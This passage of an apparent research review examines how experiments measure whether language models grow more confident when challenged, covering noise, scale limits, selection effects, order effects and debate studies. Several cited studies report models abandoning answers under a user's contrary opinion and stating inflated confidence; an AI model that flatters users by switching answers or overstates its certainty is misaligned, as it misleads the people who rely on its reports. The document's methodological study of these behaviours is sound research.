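Suppose a researcher splits a sample in two in five separate ways: by party, age, education, political knowledge and trust in the media. If the researcher tests both belief and intentions in each of the ten subgroups, that makes 20 tests, and the chance of at least one false backfire is about 40%.

The real figure would probably be lower, because the subgroups contain the same people, so the tests are not independent, and because a correction that works makes false backfires rarer. But even a 10% chance per study would yield about three spurious backfires in 30 studies, and people remember those. The 2020 review points out that readers often can't tell how many subgroups a researcher tried, or whether the researcher chose the split after seeing the data.

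Testing many claims carries the same risk. In the second of the 2022 experiments, people who had read the Marmite correction believed the claim significantly more than the control group had at first (*p* = 0.022). This was one of 21 comparisons, and the difference was no longer significant after Swire-Thompson and colleagues adjusted for multiple comparisons.

### How steady is a model's stated confidence?

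A language model's answers can vary for two reasons. First, the software usually draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely ones. Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of this randomness, but *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) notes that hosted models can still vary between runs because of how providers batch requests and route them through parts of the model. Second, two questions that mean the same thing can get different answers if they are worded differently.

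*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) treats repeated runs of an identical prompt as the equivalent of test-retest reliability in human research, and paraphrases as the equivalent of giving people two versions of a questionnaire. Repeated runs are much easier with models than with people because a model can start each run with no memory of the last.

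Run-to-run reliability differs widely between models. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, had three models predict how 340 real people had answered two survey questions about vaccines, ten times each at a low temperature. On a measure of agreement between runs, where 1 is perfect, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.97 to 0.98. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.77 on one question and 0.60 on the other, which is below the 0.70 that psychologists usually want from a single question. The models were simulating survey answers, though, not stating their confidence.

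Suppose a model's stated confidence averages 90 out of 100, and an experimenter looks at answers where it first said 60. If its confidence were as unreliable as GPT-5.4-mini's answers to its worse survey question, the formula predicts that asking again without a challenge would give 72. A challenge that truly lowered confidence by 5 points would then give 67, an apparent rise of 7 points. With a reliability of 0.97, the same challenge would give about 56, an apparent fall.

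The figures for stated confidence itself mostly come from changing the wording or the format:

- **Two phrasings of the same request.** *Look It Up* (2025) reports correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 100 factual questions, with and without web search.
- **Numbers against words.** Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had models rate their confidence from 1 to 10 or pick from ten phrases. Agreement was 0.95 for GPT 5.2 mini, 0.94 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 0.88 for Qwen 3 30B and 0.78 for Llama 3.3 70B.
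- **Three different formats.** Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested small Qwen2.5 models with a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels, and a choice between answering and passing when wrong answers cost points. The correlations between formats were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25.

The larger models look reasonably steady here, about as steady as a good questionnaire. The near-zero correlations in small models are harder to interpret, partly because deciding whether to risk an answer is a different task from rating one. The models also gave a confidence of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 numerical answers. Reliability is the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences, so when nearly all the scores are alike, even a little noise can hide those differences.

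This helps explain a result that seems to contradict the small-model one. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and several from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, ten versions of the instruction to answer a question. On two of their question sets, stated confidence in equivalent answers had a standard deviation of only about 0.01 to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it also barely changed between answers that meant different things. An experimenter using such an insensitive measure would find no entrenchment even if there was some.

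When a model's average confidence is high, regression to the mean can also raise scores that already look high. If a model usually says 95, an answer at 80 is below its average, so its confidence in that answer should tend to rise on a second asking, though someone who thinks of 80 as high would expect it to fall.

Rewording a request for confidence can change a model's score even when the answer being scored stays the same. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 for the probability that each of 99 fixed trivia answers was right. They then reworded the question, or asked for the probability that the answer was wrong and subtracted it from 1. Scores shifted by an average of 4 to 8 points out of 100, and the scores for 4% to 9% of answers moved by at least 20 points. For Claude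 Sonnet 5, some of this may be sampling noise, because the researchers couldn't set its temperature to 0 and didn't report repeating the original wording as a comparison.

Rewording the original question can also change the answer. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested 13 models and found that they switched between right and wrong answers across paraphrases. Mismatch rates reached more than 23%. As in Tran's trivia experiment, a confidence score taken after a switch applies to a different claim.

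Averaging over repeated runs reduces sampling noise, but with diminishing returns. In tests of models as judges of other models' answers, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found little further gain beyond about 20 runs. Repetition does even less about errors that a model makes every time. If *N* ratings of the same item have a correlation of ρ with one another, they carry as much information as this many independent ratings:

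$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies this formula to models judging whether answers are correct. The correlations were between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Running one confidence question fifty times would likewise precisely estimate the model's response to that wording, including any bias the wording introduces. To find out whether a four-point rise after a challenge is more than an effect of the wording, an experimenter would have to check whether it also appears under paraphrases.

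## How can scale limits, selection and order create a false rise?

Repeating and rewording a question removes a lot of noise, but confidence scores must still lie between 0 and 100. Suppose a model almost entirely rejects a claim and consistently gives it a confidence of 2. A challenge then leaves the model's view unchanged but randomly moves each score up or down by 10 points. Half of the new scores would be 12 and half would be −8, but −8 is below the scale's minimum, so those scores are recorded as 0. The average rises from 2 to 6, and the model's confidence in the claim appears to have tripled.

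This is a **floor effect**. Near the bottom of a scale, error has more room to push a score up than down. If researchers pick out the claims that scored exactly 0 the first time, the rise doesn't even need extra noise, because those scores can only stay put or go up. (That is an extreme case of regression to the mean.)

At the top of the scale, the same noise lowers the average score. A model with a steady score of 98 would average 94 after the same harmless challenge, since 108 is recorded as 100. This **ceiling effect** can look like a fall in confidence, and it can also hide real rises, because a score of 100 can't go any higher. Experiments on language models are more likely to run into the ceiling than the floor, because they usually measure confidence in the model's own answer, which tends to start high.

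In small models, nearly all the confidence scores can be near the top of the scale. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven such models 524 trivia questions, and on average 91.7% of their stated confidences were 95 or above. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B never stated a confidence below 50. Rescaling the scores afterward can't recover differences they didn't contain. Replacing the numbers with ten verbal labels didn't help, because the new prompt disrupted the answers themselves, and accuracy fell below 5% in five of the seven models.

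In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) had Gemma 3 12B choose between two latitudes for a city and then gave it advice, supposedly from another model. Advice that agreed with its choice raised its confidence by an estimated 0.17 when the prompt hid the first answer, but by only 0.01 when the prompt showed it. When the answer was shown, confidence was mostly above 0.9 anyway, so the scale's ceiling may have hidden an effect of the advice.

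A plot of the scores shows the problem, because they bunch at one end and every change from there goes in the same direction. The simplest remedy is to ask harder questions. GPT-4o got 93% of the standard latitude questions right, so Kumaran and colleagues moved the wrong latitude closer to the right one until accuracy fell to 78%. However, the results then apply only to questions that are difficult for the model.

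### Changes in log-odds

Even below the ceiling, a point of confidence doesn't mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. A rise from 0.50 to 0.52 and a rise from 0.95 to 0.97 are both two points, but the rise from 0.95 removes two-fifths of the remaining doubt. **Log-odds** make the difference visible:

$$\text{log-odds}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

On this scale, going from 0.50 to 0.52 is worth +0.08, and going from 0.95 to 0.97 is worth +0.53.

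Log-odds suit the study of belief change because Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by a factor, which is the same as adding a fixed amount to the log-odds. A challenge that halves the odds takes off 0.69 wherever confidence started:

| Confidence before | After the odds halve | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 33.3% | −16.7 | −0.69 |
| 95% | 90.5% | −4.5 | −0.69 |
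| 99% | 98.0% | −1.0 | −0.69 |

The model has responded to the challenge equally in all three cases, but someone who looked only at points might conclude that it resists changing its most confident answers. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) wanted a measure that didn't depend on the starting belief, so in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* they used log-odds to track how far each new experimental result moved a model's belief in a biological hypothesis.

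Log-odds also magnify noise near 0 and 1. An error of half a percentage point either way spans 0.04 in log-odds at 50% confidence, but 1.11 at 99%. A rise from 99% to 99.9% is as large in log-odds as a rise from 50% to 91%. Kumaran and colleagues warn that a log-odds change of +2.8, which sounds enormous, can be a rise from 75% to 98%.

A confidence of exactly 100 has infinite log-odds, so a researcher has to drop it or replace it with a slightly lower value. A rise from 95 to 100 counts as +2.3 in log-odds if the replacement is 99.5, but +4.0 if it is 99.9.

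Average confidence can even fall on one scale and rise on the other. Suppose confidence in one answer falls from 60% to 50% while confidence in another rises from 95% to 98%. The average falls by 3.5 percentage points, but the average log-odds rise by 0.27. Results are therefore worth reporting on both scales, grouped by starting confidence. A rise that appears only in log-odds, and only among answers that started above 95%, may well be noise.

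### Favourite numbers

Models also round their stated confidence. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a whole number from 0 to 100, and each model's three most common numbers made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of its scores. GPT-5.2's most common score was 95. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a score of 100 on 68.4% of questions, and 79% of those answers were correct.

Rounding can understate or exaggerate a rise in confidence. It can hide a four-point rise, or turn a one-point rise into a jump from 90 to 95. Over many answers these errors partly cancel out, but only if the answers start from varied places on the scale, and most of the answers here don't. If a model's underlying confidence in many answers is just below the point where it switches from reporting 95 to reporting 100, a trivial change in wording could raise the reported confidence in all of them by five points.

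When models round their confidence scores, the changes between scores are nearly all 0, 5 or 10 points. Dai and Wang found that a scale from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones better than the usual 0 to 100 scale in every model they tested. But each step on the shorter scale equals five points on the usual one, so it still can't show a small change in a single answer. Starting the scale at 60 left the scores bunched near the top. Token probabilities avoid the rounding.

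### Scoring only the answers that survive

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 50 with a confidence of 0.9 and 50 with a confidence of 0.6, so its average confidence is 0.75. A challenge makes it drop all 50 of the weaker answers and leaves its confidence in the others unchanged. If the researcher then averages confidence over only the answers the model kept, the average rises by 0.15 to 0.90, although the model hasn't become more confident in any of its original answers.

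In general, if *C* is the confidence in a first answer and *S* is 1 when the answer survives and 0 when it doesn't, selection alone produces this change:

$$\text{false rise} = \frac{\text{Cov}(C, S)}{P(S = 1)}$$

In the example, the covariance is 0.075 and half the answers survive, so selection raises average confidence by 0.075 / 0.5 = 0.15. The covariance is positive whenever confident answers survive more often, so this artifact normally raises the average. It can also make a real fall look like a rise. If the challenge had lowered confidence in the surviving answers from 0.90 to 0.80, the average would still have appeared to rise from 0.75 to 0.80.

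Models are more likely to keep answers they are confident in. When Gemma 3 12B couldn't see its first answer and received contrary advice from a source described as 60% accurate, it usually switched if its initial confidence was below 0.92 and usually kept its answer if its confidence was higher. Kumaran and colleagues describe the change around that threshold as cliff-like, so the worked example is plausible.

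Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found a similar pattern in newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They first asked each model for 21 verdicts on each of 240 moral scenarios. A user's contrary opinion then reversed the verdict far more often where at least four of the 21 had differed from the rest than where all 21 had agreed. The difference averaged about 40 percentage points across ten models, though Claude Opus 5 didn't change its verdict in either case. In *Room to Reconsider*, however, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the right answers in which it had at least 90% confidence, so initial confidence doesn't perfectly separate the answers a model keeps from those it abandons.

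A related mistake is to score whichever answer the model ends up with. Suppose each of the 100 questions has two options, and confidence in the 50 dropped answers falls from 0.6 to 0.2, so the model now gives 0.8 to the other option. The same data can then produce four different results:

| What the researcher scores | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First answer, all questions | 0.75 | 0.55 | −0.20 |
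| Final answer, all questions | 0.75 | 0.85 | +0.10 |
| All first answers before, survivors after | 0.75 | 0.90 | +0.15 |
| Survivors only, before and after | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

Entrenchment concerns confidence in the first answer, which fell by 0.20. Confidence in the final answer can help in deciding whether to trust that answer, but it is a poor measure of entrenchment. With two options, it can hardly fall below 0.5, and the more completely a model switches to the other option, the higher it is.

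Kumaran and colleagues avoid this by tracking confidence in the option the model chose first, whether or not the model still chose it at the end. *Geometric Parrots* (2026), which tests models that handle images, reports the model's confidence in whichever answer it gave each time. No model's average confidence moved by more than 0.079 in any condition, even where many answers changed. Because the second scores include confidence in new answers, these small shifts don't show that confidence in the original answers held steady.

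Comparing survivors with themselves, as in the last row of the table, is still slightly biased, because an answer survives partly by happening to score high the second time. Suppose some answers first score 0.55, then score either 0.45 or 0.65 with equal chance when the model is asked again. The model switches whenever the score is 0.45, so all the survivors score 0.65, and their confidence seems to have risen by 0.10 even though the true average hasn't changed. To remove the bias, a researcher has to score the first answer on every question, including those where the model switched, and do the same after a plain re-ask.

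Missing scores can also bias the sample. One comparison for Gemini 3.8 Flash in *Geometric Parrots* covers only 918 of 1,658 cases because the others lacked a valid confidence score in at least one round. If the model leaves out its score more often when it is unsure, the average will be too high. A drop in the number of scored answers between the two measurements is a warning sign. Huang and Zhang check for this kind of problem by testing whether their main results would keep the same sign if all the unusable replies had gone one way.

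### What else changes between the two measurements

An experiment may score every answer on a perfect scale and still find a false rise, because the challenge is rarely the only thing that differs between the two measurements:

- **Turn number.** The second measurement comes later in a longer conversation, and confidence can drift even when the extra turns are empty.
- **The earlier answer.** The model's first answer is usually in view by then, which can itself raise confidence.
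- **Wording.** "My answer is" may become "My final answer is".
- **The last speaker.** The second measurement usually follows someone else's argument, while the first follows only a question.
- **Sequence.** Evidence arrives in some order, and a multiple-choice question lists its options in some order.

An **order effect** is a change in an answer that comes from such features and not from what the messages say. It can push confidence either way. (Nyhan and Reifler's worry about a first rating anchoring the second probably matters little in misinformation research. Swire-Thompson and colleagues found belief changes of similar size whether studies measured people once or twice.)

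Kumaran and colleagues included a baseline in which the second prompt hid both the model's first answer and the advice, so it contained no new information. GPT-4o still switched to the other latitude 35% of the time. Random sampling caused some of these switches and the altered prompt caused others, but without the baseline, researchers could have attributed them all to the advice.

Small details of the prompt can also have opposite effects in different models. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, looked at the instruction to reply with a letter only, which makes automatic grading easier. Moving it from the challenge to the original question made Qwen2.5-3B give in 19.0 percentage points more often and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points *less* often, on the same 36 questions. (The wording of the instruction also changed slightly.)

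The order of the options affects large models less than small ones, but it still affects them. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the right answer in each of the four positions of a multiple-choice test. When models answered directly, the accuracy gap between the best and worst position was 15.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Step-by-step reasoning shrank the gap in most models, and DeepSeek-V4's fell to 1.5. But GPT-5.2 still had a gap of 20.8 points on questions in Chinese, even with reasoning.

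Those are differences in accuracy, but a bias towards one position would also distort the probability of an answer. A high score doesn't rule out this bias, since a ceiling effect can hide it. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites tests by Tamba on four models in which position bias was detectable only where accuracy was roughly 60% to 95%.

Rating scales have the same weakness. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the order of the response options shifted average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The base model was small, but a shift of that size would obscure most of the changes in confidence discussed so far.

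The order of the evidence is harder to correct for, because its effect varies so much. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) found that Gemma 4 consistently favoured what came first, but the size of the effect differed about fivefold between test conditions. When *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026) swapped the order of a correct text and a conflicting one, the effect ranged from −11.4 to +55.6 percentage points across six set-ups. In *Elicitation Matters* (2026), a language model reached different final estimates when the same observations came in a different order, whereas a conventional statistical model always reached the same ones.

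Yes-or-no questions can bias models towards "no". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) turned neutral A-or-B questions into yes-or-no questions, and in English the answers equivalent to "no" became 31% to 203% more common. The models tested were older, but Huang and Zhang found that pressure from a user strengthens a lean towards "no" in recent models. They asked each question in two opposite phrasings, so a consistent model should say "yes" to exactly one of them. On arithmetic problems, a contrary opinion lowered the combined rate of "yes" by 13.5 percentage points.

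A drift towards answering "no" could easily make a model seem more confident when it isn't. If an experimenter asks "Is your answer wrong?" before and after a challenge, the drift looks like rising confidence, though it would look like doubt if the question were "Is your answer right?"

### Counterbalancing

The usual remedy is **counterbalancing**, which means using each order equally often and averaging the results. Suppose a challenge lowers a score by 2 points, but listing the model's answer first in the second question adds 5 points and listing it last subtracts 5. The score then changes by +3 when the answer is first, which looks like entrenchment, and by −7 when it is last. The average of the two is −2, the effect of the challenge, and half the difference between them is 5, the effect of order.

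Four options have 24 possible orders, but four runs are enough to put the right answer in each position once, as Li and colleagues did. *GYROval* (2026) cites evidence that models often favour the letter "A" more than the first position, so researchers may need to rotate the letters separately. For rating scales, researchers can reverse the order in half the runs and convert the scores back. For yes-or-no questions, they can use both phrasings.

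The average is right only if the effect of order adds and subtracts equal amounts, which it can't do near the end of a scale. If the answer to one phrasing is already "no" every time, a lean towards "no" can change only the answers to the other phrasing. Huang and Zhang point out that averaging then cancels only part of the bias.

Researchers comparing orders also have to keep everything else the same. The SycEval benchmark reported that models give in more when an objection comes before their answer than when it comes after. Gupta and colleagues noticed that, for the two mildest kinds of objection, only the early version named an alternative answer. When they added a late version that also named one, models gave in less to the early objection than to the late one in three of five tests.

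Researchers can't counterbalance the order of the challenge and the second measurement, because a measurement taken before the challenge can't show its effect. They need the re-ask control instead. Huang and Zhang replay each conversation with the challenge deleted and every other character unchanged, so the turn number, the earlier answer and the wording of the final question match in both versions. Researchers can also take the first confidence score in a separate copy of the conversation, so that the model doesn't see that score when it gives the second.

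## Do models grow more confident when they debate an opponent?

A debater has to defend one position against repeated attacks, so debates are a natural place to look for entrenchment. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten language models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, argue for or against six policy motions. In each of three rounds, each model wrote a speech and then privately bet between 0 and 100 on its own victory.

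Prasad and Nguyen ran 60 debates in each of several set-ups. In one, two different models faced each other. In another, each model faced a copy of itself. In a third, the models again faced copies, but the researchers told each one that its chance of winning was exactly 50%.

| Set-up | Average first bet | Average last bet | Rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Different models | 72.9 | 83.3 | +10.4 |
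| Identical copies | 64.1 | 75.2 | +11.1 |
| Identical copies, told the odds were even | 50.0 | 57.1 | +7.1 |

In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides ended with a bet of 75 or more.

### What the bets prove

Only one side can win a debate, so accurate bets would average 50 across the two sides, even when one side was much stronger. In debates between different models, the final bets averaged 83.3, so the two sides' bets added up to about 167 instead of 100. This comparison doesn't require knowing who won, so it doesn't depend on trusting the judges.

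Two models can both reasonably bet high in a single debate, because each has access to what it has just written but not yet to what the other wrote. Two poker players with good hands can both reasonably expect to win for the same reason. But well-calibrated models wouldn't both bet high in debate after debate. Both models bet 75 or more in 37 debates (61.7%), and exactly half of those 74 bets lost. Even if the winner had also bet at least 75 in each of the other 23 debates and the loser had not, bets of that size would have won only 60 times out of 97, or 62%.

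The average change in confidence should also have been zero, because one side's chances can improve only as much as the other side's get worse. The models were already overconfident at their first bet and became more so by their last.

This is solid evidence of overconfidence, but to call it entrenchment, we would also need to know how the opponent's arguments affected the bets.

### Did the opponent cause the rise?

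None of the set-ups had models write their speeches unopposed, so there is no equivalent of the re-ask control. The timing of the bets makes this gap serious. A model bet right after its own speech, before it saw the opponent's speech from the same round:

| Bet | Own speeches written | Opponent's speeches read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 2 | 1 |
| Third | 3 | 2 |

Between its first and last bets, a model wrote two more speeches and read two of the opponent's. Let *w* be the effect of writing one speech and *r* the effect of reading one, and assume for simplicity that nothing else matters and that each speech has the same effect. Then, for debates between different models:

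$$2w + 2r = 10.4$$

So *w* and *r* add up to 5.2, but we can't determine each value from the bets alone. If writing a speech has no effect, each opposing speech raises confidence by 5.2 points, which would be entrenchment. If writing a speech adds 8 points, each opposing speech lowers confidence by 2.8. In that case the models are responding to criticism in the right direction, but their bets still rise because writing their own speeches has a larger effect.

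The first bet isn't a clean starting point either. The models had already written an opening speech, and they had read nothing from the other side. Whatever put the average at 72.9 instead of 50, it was not the opponent's arguments. (The opponent's last speech couldn't affect any bet, because it arrived after the betting was over.)

There is good reason to think *w* is above zero. Prasad and Nguyen gave the models speech templates with sections headed "Why We Win". A model asked for its chance of winning just after filling in such a section has reasons for a high number directly above the question, but no equally recent reasons for a low one.

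Writing a one-sided text can change a model's stated attitude even without an opponent. In *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025), GPT-4o's attitude to Vladimir Putin changed substantially after it wrote a positive or negative essay about him. The paper attributes this partly to a humanlike drive towards consistency, but notes that having the essay in the context may have its own effect. Either explanation could also account for rising confidence in a debate, although the study measured attitudes to a politician rather than expected chances of winning.

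A second difficulty is that the bets measure how confident a model is of winning. Prasad and Nguyen assigned the sides, so a model could be arguing for a policy it would reject if asked for its view. It could still expect to win, because winning depends on the speeches and the judges. A bet that rises from 73 to 83 therefore doesn't show that the model believes more strongly in the motion. This is a large difference from the human backfire studies, in which people were asked about claims that many of them already believed.

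A bet may not even be an honest estimate of the chance of winning. Suppose a debater gains its stake *b* if it wins and loses the same amount if it doesn't. With a probability *p* of winning, its expected gain is:

$$bp - b(1-p) = b(2p - 1)$$

The expected payout increases with *b* whenever *p* is above one half, so a debater who is 51% sure of winning should bet 100. If the payout instead penalised the squared distance between the bet and the result, the best bet would match the debater's actual confidence. At least one model in the study bet the maximum, which could reflect near-certainty or just a strategy for maximising winnings.

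### How far the self-debates answer this

Prasad and Nguyen's best evidence that models weren't simply judging themselves better than their opponents comes from debates between identical copies, where neither side is more able. The first bets were lower against copies, at 64.1, which suggests that views about the opponent explain some of the initial overconfidence. But the bets then rose by 11.1 points, slightly more than against different models.

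When the models were told that the odds were even, their first bets averaged exactly 50.0, and bets still rose by 7.1 points. A lack of information about what a fair starting bet would be therefore does not explain the increase.

About half of that average rise came from two models that opened well below 50 despite the instruction. With each of the ten models weighted equally, those two rose by about 18 points each and the other eight by between four and five. Much of the rise in those two may be a correction toward fair odds, and regression to the mean would also push their bets up. The rise among the other eight is harder to dismiss, but it is less than half the size of the rise in ordinary debates between copies.

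Prasad and Nguyen also tried a prompt that told models to consider how they might lose, and bets then rose by only 3.05 points. This suggests that the rise depends on how a model thinks about the debate and not just on turn number, because the models still wrote three speeches over three rounds.

It doesn't help the idea that opposition hardens models, though. The opponent's speeches were still there, and the rise was much smaller once the model also argued against itself. One-sided thinking explains this more naturally than a reaction to criticism does. (The prompt could also have worked as a hint that lower bets were wanted, in which case it shows little about either.)

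None of these set-ups separates *w* from *r*, because the model still writes a speech before every bet, even when it debates a copy of itself or is told the odds are even.

### Which side, and who speaks first

Assigned sides are also rarely equal. The side opposing the motion won 43 of Prasad and Nguyen's 60 debates (71.7%). A debater who knew this would bet about 72 when opposing a motion and 28 when proposing one, even against a copy of itself, so a bet above 50 from the opposing side can be sensible. This imbalance can't explain the average rise, because every point added to the opposing side's bet should come off the proposing side's, but it makes 50 the right benchmark only for the average of the two sides' bets.

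A model's own opinion of the motion may also affect its confidence. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) measured models' beliefs before having them debate. The models were more persuasive when arguing for the side they already believed, although their arguments for the other side tended to be rated higher in quality in direct comparisons. When speeches were sequential, the second speaker also had an advantage. If a model raises its bet after being assigned its preferred side or the last speech, the increase may therefore reflect a real advantage.

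Prasad and Nguyen's bets partly avoid this problem because each model bets before reading the other's latest speech. Elsewhere, the order of speakers seems to matter little. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), it affected accuracy more than anonymity or temperature did, but the effect was still small on five datasets. Hiding the earlier rounds from the models made a clearer difference, lowering accuracy on one dataset from 83.6% to 78.8%.

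The same paper found that models' confidence in the second round correlated at 0.69 with their confidence in the first, but at only 0.10 with being right. Models that began the debates more confident tended to stay more confident, whether or not they were right.

### When models defend their own answers

Letting models choose their own positions removes the problem of assigned sides. In *CRAwDAD*, Vamosi and Forkert (2026) did this with two reasoning models, Qwen3-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, on 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. One model, picked at random, answered first and stated its confidence from 0 to 1. The other checked the answer. If the second model disagreed, the first could change its answer or defend it. After a defense, the second model got a final reply.

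Models that defended their answers did not lose confidence, and models that changed their answers often became considerably more confident. Neither finding is entrenchment, although both resemble the debate result.

The defending models held steady under criticism, which is persistence rather than growing confidence. Their confidence often had little room to rise because it was extremely high from the start, and it never fell below 60%. In one debate that Vamosi and Forkert print in full, two models disagree about how to measure the effect of supply on price. Qwen3 answers "no" with a confidence of 1.0, receives an objection, and repeats its answer with the same confidence, which could not have risen because 1.0 is the maximum.

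The defenders are also a selected group, since they are the models that kept their answers. Vamosi and Forkert found that models were more likely to give way to a more confident opponent. The cases where criticism had the most effect will therefore often be among the models that changed their answers.

The models that switched answers became more confident in the *new* answer. In the same debate, DeepSeek-R1 begins with "yes" at 0.9 confidence and ends with "no" at 0.9. Since there are only two possible answers, its confidence in "yes" has fallen from 0.9 to about 0.1, though its stated confidence hasn't changed.

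Some of that new confidence was justified, because debate raised Qwen3's accuracy from 84.2% to 89.4% and DeepSeek-R1's from 78.0% to 87.5%. Debate changed wrong answers to right ones far more often than the reverse.

Another problem is that Vamosi and Forkert told both models to "Be confident in your thinking". They added this instruction because the models had doubted themselves and taken too long to respond in early trials, but they did not test the models without it. They also used only one pair of models and had no condition in which a model reconsidered its answer without a critic, so we can't say how much the critic contributed to the final confidence scores.

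Other studies of models in discussion have also found rising confidence. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), models with different personas discussed moral questions and chose a score from 1 to 5. The token probability of the chosen score was higher after the discussion than before it, whether or not the choice had changed. This measure also mixes confidence in old and new answers, which makes the rise hard to interpret.

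In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), stated confidence rose by 10.49 points over discussions that ended in a wrong answer and by 5.54 points over those that ended in a right one. The wrong discussions ended near 90% confidence, so they must have started near 80%. The right ones finished somewhat higher after a smaller rise, so they must have started higher and had less room to climb. That could explain the gap even if arguing didn't help errors most. Confidence also rose when a model switched answers, which again isn't confidence in its original claim.

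### What happens without an opponent

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, come closest to providing the missing control. They had teams of ten copies of a small model answer hard maths problems and multiple-choice questions over three rounds. In one condition, each copy received the others' answers, reasoning and stated confidence before revising its own answer. In another, each copy received a similar revision prompt and its own previous answer, but nothing from the other copies. In a third, each copy received reasoning about unrelated problems, which made the prompt longer without adding relevant arguments.

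Average stated confidence in the last round was almost the same in all three:

| Model and task | With peers | Alone | With irrelevant reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 97.9 | 97.7 | 98.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B, maths | 98.1 | 97.9 | 98.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 89.3 | 88.1 | 90.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 95.1 | 93.5 | 94.8 |
| Ministral-3-8B, multiple choice | 98.9 | 98.2 | 99.3 |
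| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 84.7 | 85.9 | 85.5 |

Seeing peers changed final confidence by between −1.2 and +1.6 points compared with revising alone. In five of the six rows, confidence was higher after irrelevant reasoning than after relevant reasoning from peers. Bertalanič and Fortuna's control conditions thus give little support to their claim that conformity "inflates confidence uniformly".

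These numbers don't establish whether models grow more confident in adversarial debates. Before the copies exchanged anything, between 78.5% and 95.6% of the confidence scores were already at 100, so the ceiling could have hidden a large effect, especially in Qwen and Ministral. Many of the peers agreed, so they weren't opponents, and each score applied to the copy's current answer, which could have changed. The comparison does show that high confidence after a discussion can't be attributed to the discussion by default. On the maths problems, Ministral was right 14.4% of the time with peers and 37.3% of the time alone, and its confidence was about 98 in both cases.

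A control without an opponent also makes a large difference when researchers count changed answers instead of measuring confidence. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to five copies of GPT-4o and kept the questions on which the copies disagreed. Each copy then answered again under three conditions, starting from the same first answer each time. In one condition, the copies saw the others' answers and reasoning, and they changed 50.6% of their answers. In another, they were asked to reconsider with no information about the others, and they still changed 37.0%.

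The wording of the control prompt also affects the result. In a separate test, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again, but 16.7% when told to reconsider. A debate study would therefore measure a smaller effect from the opponent if its baseline prompt told the model to reconsider than if it only asked the model to answer again.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) measured how confident judges became after hearing arguments. Judges who heard a single adviser argue one case became more confident, going from 57.4% to 73.4%, but less accurate. Judges who heard two debaters on questions from the same subtopic became more accurate, and their confidence rose less, from 58.2% to 67.9%. Judges aren't defending a position, so this result doesn't carry over directly to debaters, but we would expect it if hearing or writing one side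 of a case raises confidence and hearing the other side limits it.

No one seems to have repeated Prasad and Nguyen's betting experiment on models released in 2026, with or without an unopposed condition. The missing baseline could differ greatly between newer models. In Hao and colleagues' no-peer condition, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%.

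## What happens to a model's confidence when another source contradicts it?

In Prasad and Nguyen's debates, each model wrote a speech and read one between bets, so we can't tell which raised its confidence. Kumaran and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and University College London, separated the influence of a model's own earlier answer from that of an opposing answer by independently varying whether the prompt contained each one.

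Kumaran, Fleming and their co-authors found that models become more confident in an answer when it is visible to them, and that models overreact to contradiction. The figures below come from the 2025 version of the study. The abstract of the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026 reports the same two effects.

### Hiding the first answer

Each trial had two turns. In the first, Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city, for example 16.8 or 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The wrong option was 50% above or below the right one, and the model got about three-quarters of the questions right. In the second turn, the prompt included another language model's answer and stated accuracy, and Gemma could change its own answer. The researchers invented this adviser and chose its answers.

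They varied three features of the second prompt:

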